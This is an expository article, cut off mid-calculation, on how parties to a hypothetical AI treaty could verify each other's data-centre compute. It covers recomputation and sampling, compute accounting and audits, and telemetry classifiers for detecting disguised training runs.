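# Byte-level verification and aggregate attestation of AI computing under a treaty

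## What a treaty verifier needs to know, and the two levels of checking

AI compute verification is a set of methods that one party to an agreement on artificial intelligence can use to check what another party's data centres compute. Such agreements are still hypothetical, but they might cap the computing power used to develop any new model or require a model to be tested before release. Researchers are designing the checks before the treaties exist because a state has little reason to hold back if it cannot see whether its rival complies. Arms control offers a precedent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write that new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals towards the end of the Cold War and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

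### Training, inference and the chips they share

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that applies them to an input. Training produces the weights. Chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error in its outputs, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A single training or inference job is called a workload.

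Both kinds run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs. Their work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for fractions. A high-end accelerator performs about 10^15 of them per second. The total FLOPs used in a training run are a rough proxy for how capable the resulting model is, and so for how much risk it carries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore use a ceiling on training compute as one of their test cases. They acknowledge that the ceiling is a substitute for rules that nobody yet knows how to write well.

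Chips are easier for a verifier to monitor than data, algorithms or electricity, which AI also needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Chips are bulky and countable, and they come from few places. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

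### Two parties who distrust each other's hardware

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose data centre is being checked, and it tries to show, truthfully or not, that it complies. The verifier does the checking, and in a treaty it is usually a rival state or a body acting for that state. If both sides accept the same limits, each state is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Checking starts from a declaration, in which the prover states what chips it has and what it used them for. The details can stay confidential as long as the declaration is specific enough that checking could show it to be false.

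A verifier must guard against forged evidence, because the prover owns the chips, runs the software and controls the building. The prover, in turn, risks having model weights and customers' data stolen, because any device that inspects a computation sits close to them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which both parties are states with the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world and each colludes with all of its domestic companies.

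On that assumption, neither state can rely on a chip that the other made, and designing one jointly would also be difficult. Cankaya reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal circuits. That record casts doubt on every method that needs a mutually trusted processor, and it is why some designs let each side check with its own machines and compare the results.

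### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's job into four tasks, and their labels have become common currency in the field:

- **1A: declared workloads are described correctly.** If the prover declares that certain chips trained a certain model on certain data, they did.
- **1B: declared workloads comply with the rules.** A declaration can be honest and still describe a violation, such as a deployment without the required approval.
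- **2A: no undeclared workloads run on known chips.** The declarations account for everything that the declared data centres did.
- **2B: no unknown chips exist** in numbers that matter, whether in an undeclared part of a known data centre, in hidden data centres or scattered over many small sites.

If all four claims hold, there is no large-scale violation, because every large-scale use of chips is permitted and accurately declared. Separating the tasks also shows where a scheme is weak. A prover who intends to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the whole scheme is about as good as its worst-covered task. Baker and colleagues note that small violations under several tasks can add up to a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each task lower than the threshold for the whole, for instance at half.

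"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end accelerators working for several months. The restriction is partly political, because checking small computers would intrude on ordinary users, and partly statistical, because small violations are hard to distinguish from noise using random samples and approximate measurements.

The evidence for one task often depends on assumptions about another. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies a verifier who has only a trusted electricity meter and wants to know whether a data centre did more work than it declared (task 2A). The verifier has to assume that the declared work really ran (task 1A), because the meter cannot confirm it. If the declared job was fictitious, the electricity attributed to it could have powered something else. Task 2B needs separate evidence, because a record of what the declared chips did does not show whether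 other chips exist. Finding undeclared chips, even inside a known data centre, depends mainly on physical inspection, tracking chips from the factory onwards, and intelligence work.

### Exact contents or summary properties

Methods for tasks 1A, 1B and 2A fall into two broad levels. Byte-level verification checks the exact inputs, outputs or intermediate data of individual computations, usually on a random sample. Suppose the prover declares that a given model answered a given request with a given text. The verifier can rerun the same model on the same request, on a machine the verifier controls, and compare the result with the record. This rerun is called recomputation.

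Aggregate attestation gives the verifier a checkable statement about a summary property only. The statement might be that a data centre performed fewer than some number of FLOP in a quarter, or that a group of chips served a model and did not train one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both the amount of compute and its split between training and inference as possible to verify now or in the near future.

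Neither term is standard. Scher and Thiergart write of "workload classification" when the verifier sorts jobs into types from high-level measurements, and of "partial re-running" when it repeats declared jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses "workload attestation" for statements that a protected part of a chip generates about the job the chip ran. "Compute accounting" is the hardest of these terms to place because it can involve both levels. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and the verifier confirms the register, perhaps by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have occurred. That is an aggregate conclusion, though some of the evidence for it may be exact to the byte.

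Cankaya expects that aggregates will not be enough by themselves. He considers total training FLOP and the split between training and inference too coarse to stop covert development or deployment. The rules he has in mind include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses. For those he is surely right, because an approved model can use the same FLOP to write fraudulent messages as to answer homework questions, and both count as inference. His argument is much weaker against a treaty whose only rule is a ceiling on a total. Such a treaty limits the aggregate itself, so the remaining question is whether anyone can measure it accurately when the prover wants the result to be low.

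### How fine the evidence is, and how much of it the verifier sees

How finely the evidence describes a computation is separate from how much of that evidence reaches the verifier. The evidence can be detailed or coarse, and the verifier can receive much or little of it. All four combinations occur, so byte-level verification is not necessarily more intrusive than aggregate attestation.

Evidence can cover every byte while showing the verifier almost nothing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes hashes (short fingerprints, explained below) of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, so it learns nothing about the traffic beyond what their number and timing reveal. The prover could also provide equally detailed evidence by handing over its full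 logs, including every customer request and every set of weights. No rival state would agree to that, but byte-level checks probably have a reputation for being intrusive because people imagine this kind of disclosure.

Coarse evidence also varies in how much it reveals. A yes-or-no statement that the quarter's total compute stayed under the ceiling reveals very little, but the total itself can reveal a good deal. For example, a rival who knows how much compute a developer used for training last quarter can estimate the size of its next model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or compute capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

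The secrecy of a scheme depends on what leaves the place where the checking happens. In byte-level schemes, that place is often a secure evaluation environment, an isolated facility that takes in confidential data and lets out only an agreed result. Unlike a meter reading, byte-level evidence requires someone to keep the underlying data. In the design of Cankaya and colleagues, the prover stores it for a period that the agreement sets, or longer if it wants to keep the ability to prove that it complied. This archive contains everything the data centre received and sent, which makes it a target for theft.

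### Commitments and challenges

A standard cryptographic tool, the commitment, lets a verifier hold evidence without seeing it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The same data always produce the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that produce it. Once the verifier holds the hash, the prover cannot change the data without detection. The hash also does not reveal the data, provided they are hard to guess.

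A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single hash. The prover hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which commits the prover to the whole collection. To open a single record later, the prover shows the record and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the top, about 20 for a million records. The other records stay hidden. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses such a tree to give a verifier access to chosen points of a long computation.

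A challenge is the verifier's demand, after the fact, that the prover produce the data behind a chosen commitment. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training, explicitly assumes that the random selection of commitments to challenge happens only after the prover has finished the work and posted its commitments. A prover who knew the selection in advance could do honest work on those records and cheat on the rest.

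Cankaya distinguishes three ways a challenge can go wrong. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the prover has failed outright. If the data match but recomputation gives a different output, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and an investigation has to determine which. If the two sides' checking machines give different results, no result leaves the facility, and the discrepancy also requires investigation.

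### A cheat who must not be caught

Random challenges leave most records unchecked, and whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of opponent. Cryptographers used to work with two models. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may do anything. Protection against malicious parties tends to be very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a party in between, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They expected to find such parties in political and diplomatic dealings, among other settings.

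Aumann and Lindell guarantee that any attempt to cheat will be detected with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a program and the other opens one at random to inspect it, so a single bad copy is caught half the time. With ten copies, the factor rises to 9/10. The risk of detection deters cheating, but Aumann and Lindell are clear that an attempt can still succeed.

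Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from the violation, any detection rate above 10% is enough. A covert attacker also has to stay hidden every time, unlike an open attacker, who can fail repeatedly and try again.

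The inequality's cost and gain terms are both uncertain, though. The cost term depends on whether the prover is blamed for a failed hash, but the failure doesn't show whether cheating or a stray bit flip caused it. A prover who can plausibly claim a malfunction faces a much smaller penalty if caught. A verifier who treats every error as cheating will wreck the treaty, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. As for the gain term, a state that believed a few months of secret training would settle the competition for good might accept near-certain exposure. Sampling would then give warning of the violation but not deter it.

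### The sampling rule

How many challenges are enough? Suppose a fraction p of the committed records is false and the verifier picks records at random. One pick lands on an honest record with probability 1 − p. For k independent picks, the chance that all of them land on honest records is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one lands on a false record, which is all the verifier needs, is therefore

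1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the standard example, from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The chance that every challenge misses the false records is (0.999)^3,200, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches the misreporting about 96% of the time. The total number of records does not appear in the formula. When the false share p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times the number of challenges k, so cheating that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many challenges to catch at the same rate. That means 320 challenges if 1% of records are false, and 32,000 if 0.01% are.

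Suppose a verifier observes a declared data centre with 200,000 accelerators for 90 days. This size is realistic, since Baker and colleagues considered hundreds of thousands of chips a plausible threshold for verification even in early 2025, and Cankaya and colleagues design for 100,000 accelerators or more. Over the 90 days, the centre must account for 18 million accelerator-days, or 432 million accelerator-hours. If each record covers one accelerator-hour, a false share of 0.1% corresponds to 200 accelerators doing undeclared work for the whole period, or to the entire centre doing so for a little over two hours. The 3,200 challenges needed for a 96% chance of catching this amount to about 36 a day.

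The verifier has to make each record cover the same amount of compute, or sample records in proportion to the compute they cover. If each record were a whole job, one long training run would count the same as one chat message, and a large violation could make up only a tiny fraction of the records.

The challenges seem very likely to catch violations at the scale Baker and colleagues care about. Two thousand accelerators are 1% of the centre, and 3,200 challenges would miss a false share of that size less than once in a trillion times. But the rule rests on two assumptions, and a prover would rather attack those than risk being caught by a random challenge.

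One assumption is that the record is complete. Random sampling can only catch work that is in the record. If 2,000 accelerators do work that leaves no record, p is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many challenges the verifier makes. The sampling rule therefore covers task 1A but not 2A, unless something else ensures that the record includes every computation, or at least everything that enters and leaves the building.

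The other is that each check is decisive, always rejecting a false record and accepting an accurate one. Recomputation alone does not guarantee this, because accelerators round their results, and the rounding varies with the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows those conditions can reproduce the output of common inference software to the last bit, except in a few routines, so the check becomes pass or fail.

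Without exact matching, the verifier must accept any result within a set tolerance. Alimoğlu (2026) argues in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI Workflows* that the choice of threshold then limits what checking can achieve. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the 96% chance of detection falls to 80%, but more challenges can raise it again. They can't help when a false record falls within the tolerance, because it passes every check. Tightening the tolerance makes honest records more likely to fail. If one honest record in a thousand failed by accident, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false alarms every 90 days, each an accusation against a rival state.

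Aggregate measurements don't depend on chance the way sampling does, because a meter covers the whole period, but they are limited by their margin of error. For a centre of this size, a 5% uncertainty in the total is equivalent to the output of 10,000 accelerators.

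## Adding up total compute

Compute accounting requires the prover to explain how it used its accelerator-hours. The obvious rule to enforce this way is a ceiling on training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as relatively simple and cheap to calculate, and such a ceiling as fairly hard to dodge, since a developer who cuts the compute for a model generally gets a less capable one.

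### From a register to a balance

Adding up total compute starts with a register of the type and location of every accelerator. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately with simple methods. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A register can also begin at the factory. Under Plan A, a proposed deal on AI between the United States and China, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would register and submit to inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing it to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which already require much the same paperwork from manufacturers and pharmacies.

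A register that covers only chips on a state's own territory will miss the compute its companies use remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 such remote use supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI compute. The register therefore has to record who uses each chip as well as where it is.

The second step is to calculate capacity, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours in the period. The centre from the sampling example, with 200,000 accelerators over 90 days, has 432 million accelerator-hours. To convert hours into FLOP, the verifier multiplies by each chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the fraction of that speed it achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large training run.

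The prover then assigns every accelerator-hour to a declared workload or to idleness, and the verifier checks the sum:

capacity = declared workloads + idle time + unexplained time.

A matching total proves very little, because the prover supplies every entry on the right-hand side and can always make the sum match by labeling any remaining hours idle. The strength of the check depends on how many of the reported hours the verifier can confirm with evidence that the prover could not have fabricated.

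### Proving that a run did not happen

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. To enforce it, each side needs to know that the other has carried out no undeclared run of that size. Since no one can observe the absence of a run directly, a verifier can instead show that too few computing hours were left over for one.

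Let U be the number of accelerator-hours that the verifier could not confirm, s the peak number of FLOP per accelerator-hour, and u the utilisation. The largest run that could hide in the unconfirmed hours is then

U × s × u.

If this is below the threshold, no forbidden run took place on the registered chips.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. An accelerator with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 40% utilisation, so the forbidden run would need about 69 million accelerator-hours, or 16% of the centre's capacity for the 90 days. A verifier who has confirmed more than 84% of the hours can rule the run out. A verifier who doesn't want to assume a utilisation rate would use the peak speed instead. The run would then need 28 million accelerator-hours, and the verifier would have to confirm nearly 94% of the total.

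These percentages apply to one centre and one period, but a training run can last longer than 90 days and use several sites. If a tenth of the hours remain unconfirmed each quarter, the centre could hide 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the first quarter and pass the threshold during the second. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its run over many sites. They think the verifier may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. The verifier adds together the unconfirmed hours from all these centres.

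For this treaty, the verifier can confirm an hour of chip time by showing that the chip was serving a model to customers, without knowing exactly what it computed. Measurements of the chip's activity (telemetry) or signed receipts from the chip might show this. Declared training runs need better evidence, because the verifier has to know that each run used the hours assigned to it and that two declared runs did not together produce one larger model. Scher and Thiergart's partial re-running could supply that evidence, but they call the mutually trusted infrastructure it needs "a tall order". An idle chip produces no output to recompute, so the verifier has to rely on electricity meters, cameras and visits.

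Some hours will always remain unconfirmed, and how many a treaty can tolerate is a political question. War on the Rocks describes the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a seismologist's estimate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

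### The books of an AI company

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe what such accounts could look like inside an AI company. Their aim is "pacing", which means slowing AI development by moving compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses. They propose that companies regularly publish reports on how they divide their compute, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, and have an independent auditor check the figures.

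A week earlier, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must establish both that the compute the auditor can see is divided as claimed (task 1A) and that there is no other compute the auditor can't see (tasks 2A and 2B).

Dean and Larsen start with a log of every workload. It has four types of entry: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring, in which one model checks the work of another. Each entry gives the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, the time window and the responsible person or account. A research entry must also include the job's code and datasets, and pointers to the agent that launched it and any jobs it launched. An inference entry records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes the transcript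 unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it. In their sample log, a single training job on one dataset uses 96,000 GPU-hours.

The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia accelerator introduced in 2022. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, an hour on it counts as 2.5 H100-hours. However, there is no single correct ratio. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as measurable properties of compute, and a new chip may improve on one of these far more than on another. Training tends to depend on arithmetic speed, while generating text depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory.

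The choice of ratio can shift the result considerably. A company might serve customers on 100,000 H100s and do research on 100,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research uses 71% of the company's compute. At a ratio of 2, it uses 67%. The share changes by almost five percentage points even though nobody has hidden anything. Dean and Larsen sensibly want companies to publish their ratios.

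Next, people and AI classifiers sort the workloads into "capabilities" and everything else. The capabilities class is deliberately broad and covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training better models, experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports these activities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think this matters little as long as nobody can use the compute outside the class to advance capabilities substantially. The classification depends mostly on that condition, which an auditor could test only by understanding what the research was for.

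The last category is idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% is customer inference that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen add this to the capabilities total, which brings it to 66%. After reallocation, the capabilities total falls to 20% and the share for customers rises to 51%.

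### Disclosure and audit

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish how it divided its compute. The disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects outside the capabilities class, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.

If a tenth of the compute in the sampled class really belongs under capabilities, the chance that at least one of the 30 sampled projects is mislabelled is about 96%. If only a hundredth does, the chance falls to 26%. But fortnightly disclosures would cover 780 projects over a year, and that larger sample would almost certainly include a mislabelled project even in the second case. Relying on the sample assumes, optimistically, that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description. The sample also leaves out idle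 chips.

Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures through a channel that carries legal liability for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of frontier AI developers, and moving later to financial reports or a dedicated law. The liability would give a chief executive and a board reason to check the figures themselves. Executives could still lie, or employees could conspire without their knowledge. Dean and Larsen worry more about compute outside the company's own books and capabilities work recorded in the wrong category, partly because both can happen without anyone telling an explicit lie. Staff who know that one category is capped will tend to put borderline projects in another.

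### How far to trust the 6%

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to game it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a projection for a proposed audit. In the version on the AI Futures Project blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published relatively quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

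The effect of the 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap that would limit capabilities work to 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of the capabilities figure, a company that reports 15% might be at 16%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all compute, the company might be at 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The second reading is the cautious one, since the compute for hidden work can be taken from any category.

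On that reading, the margin is tight. Idle time is 7% of the compute in the example, so an auditor with no evidence about idle chips would exceed the 6% allowance on that basis alone. The change of conversion ratio above would use up most of it. If idle time, conversion, classification and outside compute each got an equal share of the allowance, or 1.5 points, the auditor would have to confirm nearly four-fifths of the idle time and keep each of the other three errors within 1.5 points.

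If a company opens its code, logs and offices to an auditor, a 6% margin seems attainable for everything in the log. It seems less attainable for outside compute, which does not appear in the company's records. Both parts are harder under a treaty. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China's remote use of foreign chips is more than three times the margin, so a register that missed it would put the total outside the margin even if the log were accurate. No state will let a rival read its transcripts and training code, and there is no court in which to sue a government for a false disclosure. The 6% is therefore better read as what a good audit of a cooperative company might achieve than as a figure for two hostile states.

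### How much compute 6% can hide

Even if a treaty verifier did reach 6%, the hidden amount could be large. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, 200,000 accelerators perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

in 90 days. Six per cent of this is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. One data centre could thus hide almost two such training runs every quarter without upsetting its accounts.

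The FLOP figure also depends on the chips' utilisation, which is uncertain. If they ran at 45%, the total would be an eighth higher, a difference of twice the 6% margin. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by counting hours, but a treaty that sets its ceiling in FLOP can't do the same.

A dishonest prover who knows the margin of error will underreport by the full margin every quarter and at every site, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out as honest mistakes do. Over a year, the centre in the example could hide about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^26 used earlier.

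The same percentage also represents far more compute for the United States than for China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. At that ratio, 6% of the American total would be about as much as China has altogether, while 6% of the Chinese total would be less than 0.5% of the American total. China would therefore have good reason to ask for an absolute limit.

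A fixed error also hides more capability each year, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes how the cost of training a model to a given performance falls as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Only the algorithmic improvements matter here, since cheaper hardware doesn't change what a given number of FLOP can do. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years the hidden 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve what takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. The comparison with GPT-4 already understates the hidden capability, since a developer who used the same compute now would get a considerably better model.

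Better algorithms also help honest developers, so the hidden run does not catch up with the open ones. On the same assumption, a run on 6% of a centre's compute trails a run on all of it by about four years. That lag would reassure a verifier worried only about a rival pulling ahead of everyone else. It would not be enough if the treaty aims to prevent a particular dangerous capability from appearing at all, or if it caps open training so low that 6% of capacity is large by comparison. In those cases, the parties would have to lower both the ceiling and the permitted error as algorithms improve.

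### What the total leaves open

If the accounts are accurate, the verifier knows that no training run on the registered chips used more than a certain amount of compute, which is what a ceiling requires. The accounts reveal much less about inference. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to generate one token, so a total of 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP could be 3 × 10^14 tokens from a model with a trillion weights, or ten times as many from a model a tenth of the size. The total also doesn't show whether the model was approved or banned.

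An auditor also can't tell from a total what data went into a training run or what the result was for. Training on biology papers can use the same amount of compute as training on novels. Totals alone are therefore not enough to verify some of the limits that people now propose, such as a deployment lag, under which a company may use only models of at least a certain age for its AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) weighs this lag against a cap on research compute. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to make sure that none of the company's internal workloads runs a restricted model, which requires every log entry to name the right model.

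### Inference done for training

The line between training and inference is uncertain, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a programming problem. A grader scores the rollouts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. The chips produce rollouts with fixed weights, just as they produce a customer's answer, so the computation is inference even though its only purpose is training.

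The share of the compute that goes into rollouts can be large. A common approximation puts the cost of generating a token at two operations per weight and the cost of training on it at six. If the developer generates k tokens for every token that it trains on, rollouts account for

2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3)

of the FLOP. For k = 1 this is a quarter. For k = 3, where the developer discards two-thirds of what the model writes, it is half. The share of chip-hours is higher still because chips usually generate text at lower utilisation than they train. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for training, k = 3 puts four-fifths of the hours into rollouts.

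A ceiling that counted only the adjustment of weights would miss all of this. With k = 3, a developer could stay just under 10^26 FLOP of "training" and spend 2 × 10^26 on the run. The gap mattered less when legislators first wrote compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, notes that pre-training, the initial phase of learning from a huge body of text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely on reasoning training after pre-training, on synthetic data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Synthetic data and distillation, like rollouts, use inference to produce training data.

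Dean and Larsen sort rollouts twice. They first list them in the log as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's coding agents. They then classify them by purpose, counting them as capabilities work if they serve to make a model more capable. That is the right rule for a cap on research, and a treaty with a ceiling on training would need a similar one. But it makes the accounts depend on purpose, which no measurement of the chip can show, since the same model, software and hardware may produce a rollout one minute and a customer's answer the next.

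The purpose of a computation can also change after it runs. A company may answer a customer's question today, keep the transcript and train on it in three months. By then, it has published six disclosures that list the work as customer service. Dean and Larsen provide for this with the field that records whether inference feeds into training. An auditor can confirm a "yes" by finding the transcript in a training dataset, but confirming a "no" requires knowing what went into every later training run, including any text the company paraphrased first.

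## Telling training from inference by chip telemetry

Compute accounts need evidence that the chips listed under inference were not secretly training. Telemetry, such as readings of power draw, memory use and utilisation, can supply some of this evidence without revealing the computation itself. A program called a classifier uses the readings to label each stretch of time as training or something else.

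### Why the traces differ

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Inference uses only forward passes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found the update to be the most recognisable part of training. They expect memory speed to limit the update more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip draws less current for a moment.

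In large training runs, the power use of many chips also rises and falls together. Each chip processes its own part of the batch, and then all of them exchange gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) before the next step. Power use drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, during which the data centre's power use fluctuated by tens of megawatts.

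Inference has no such shared rhythm, because chips that answer different customers don't need to wait for each other. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the chips shift between reading the prompt (prefill), which takes heavy computation, writing the answer (decode), which draws less power, and sitting idle. In earlier measurements from cloud data centres, reported in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), training left only about 3% of the available power unused because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

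A single measurement is not enough to tell training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found that the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the training range in 101 of 286 non-training configurations. A classifier therefore has to look at how several measurements change over time.

### Nine readings a second

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They used nine Nvidia GPU models from four generations, from a laptop card to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. They recorded 1,404 runs totalling about 117 GPU-hours:

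- 867 runs of training, on models with up to 70 billion weights, of which 421 were disguised
- 352 runs of inference, mostly with language models
- 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, including idle chips

Their software read nine counters once a second through NVML, Nvidia's standard management library: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

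The software then cut each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Some are simple averages and spreads, while others capture timing, such as how closely power at one moment resembles power a few seconds later. A random forest of 400 decision trees labels each window from these features. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples, and the forest combines the trees' votes. The version meant for deployment first classifies the work as machine learning or not. It then classifies machine-learning work as training or inference from the shape of the signals, ignoring absolute levels that differ from chip to chip.

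On runs it had not seen before, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Its accuracy on ordinary workloads stayed above 99% even when its training data did not include the GPU model being tested. The paper also reports 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-positive rate, since the inference runs were not disguised. Perhaps the 100% figure is for whole runs and the 3.06% figure is for windows.

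### When the operator disguises training

The experiment continued as a contest over five rounds. In each round, the attackers tried new ways to make training look like something else, and the defenders retrained the classifier. By the end there were 20 families of strategies. In the fifth round, the attackers could inspect the classifier.

| Round | Detection by the existing classifier | Detection after retraining on other strategies only |
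|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, classifier known | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy every time. The last column shows how well the classifier performed without those examples in its training. The average over the 20 families is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the fifth round, and five families fall below 90%.

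If a prover invents a strategy and uses it immediately, it faces the classifier in the middle column, where the worst results are much lower. Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty, that scenario would be closer to the normal case, because a state will want to inspect any software used to accuse it of cheating and could build a similar classifier anyway. A treaty verifier should therefore plan for a detection rate of at most 43% per window, rather than 98%.

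The multi-GPU results are more encouraging, since any run large enough to matter uses thousands of chips. But those strategies were devised before the attackers could see inside the classifier, and no machine in the experiment had more than eight GPUs. Disguising training also slows it, by 28–69% for the four strategies Gargiulo and Kulp tested on a single accelerator.

### False alarms across a data centre

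An error rate of 3.06% sounds small until a verifier applies it to an entire data centre. Suppose the 200,000 accelerators from the earlier examples sit in 25,000 servers of eight, and the verifier classifies one 30-second window from each server every hour. That makes 600,000 labels a day. If none of the servers is training, the verifier still gets

600,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 18,400
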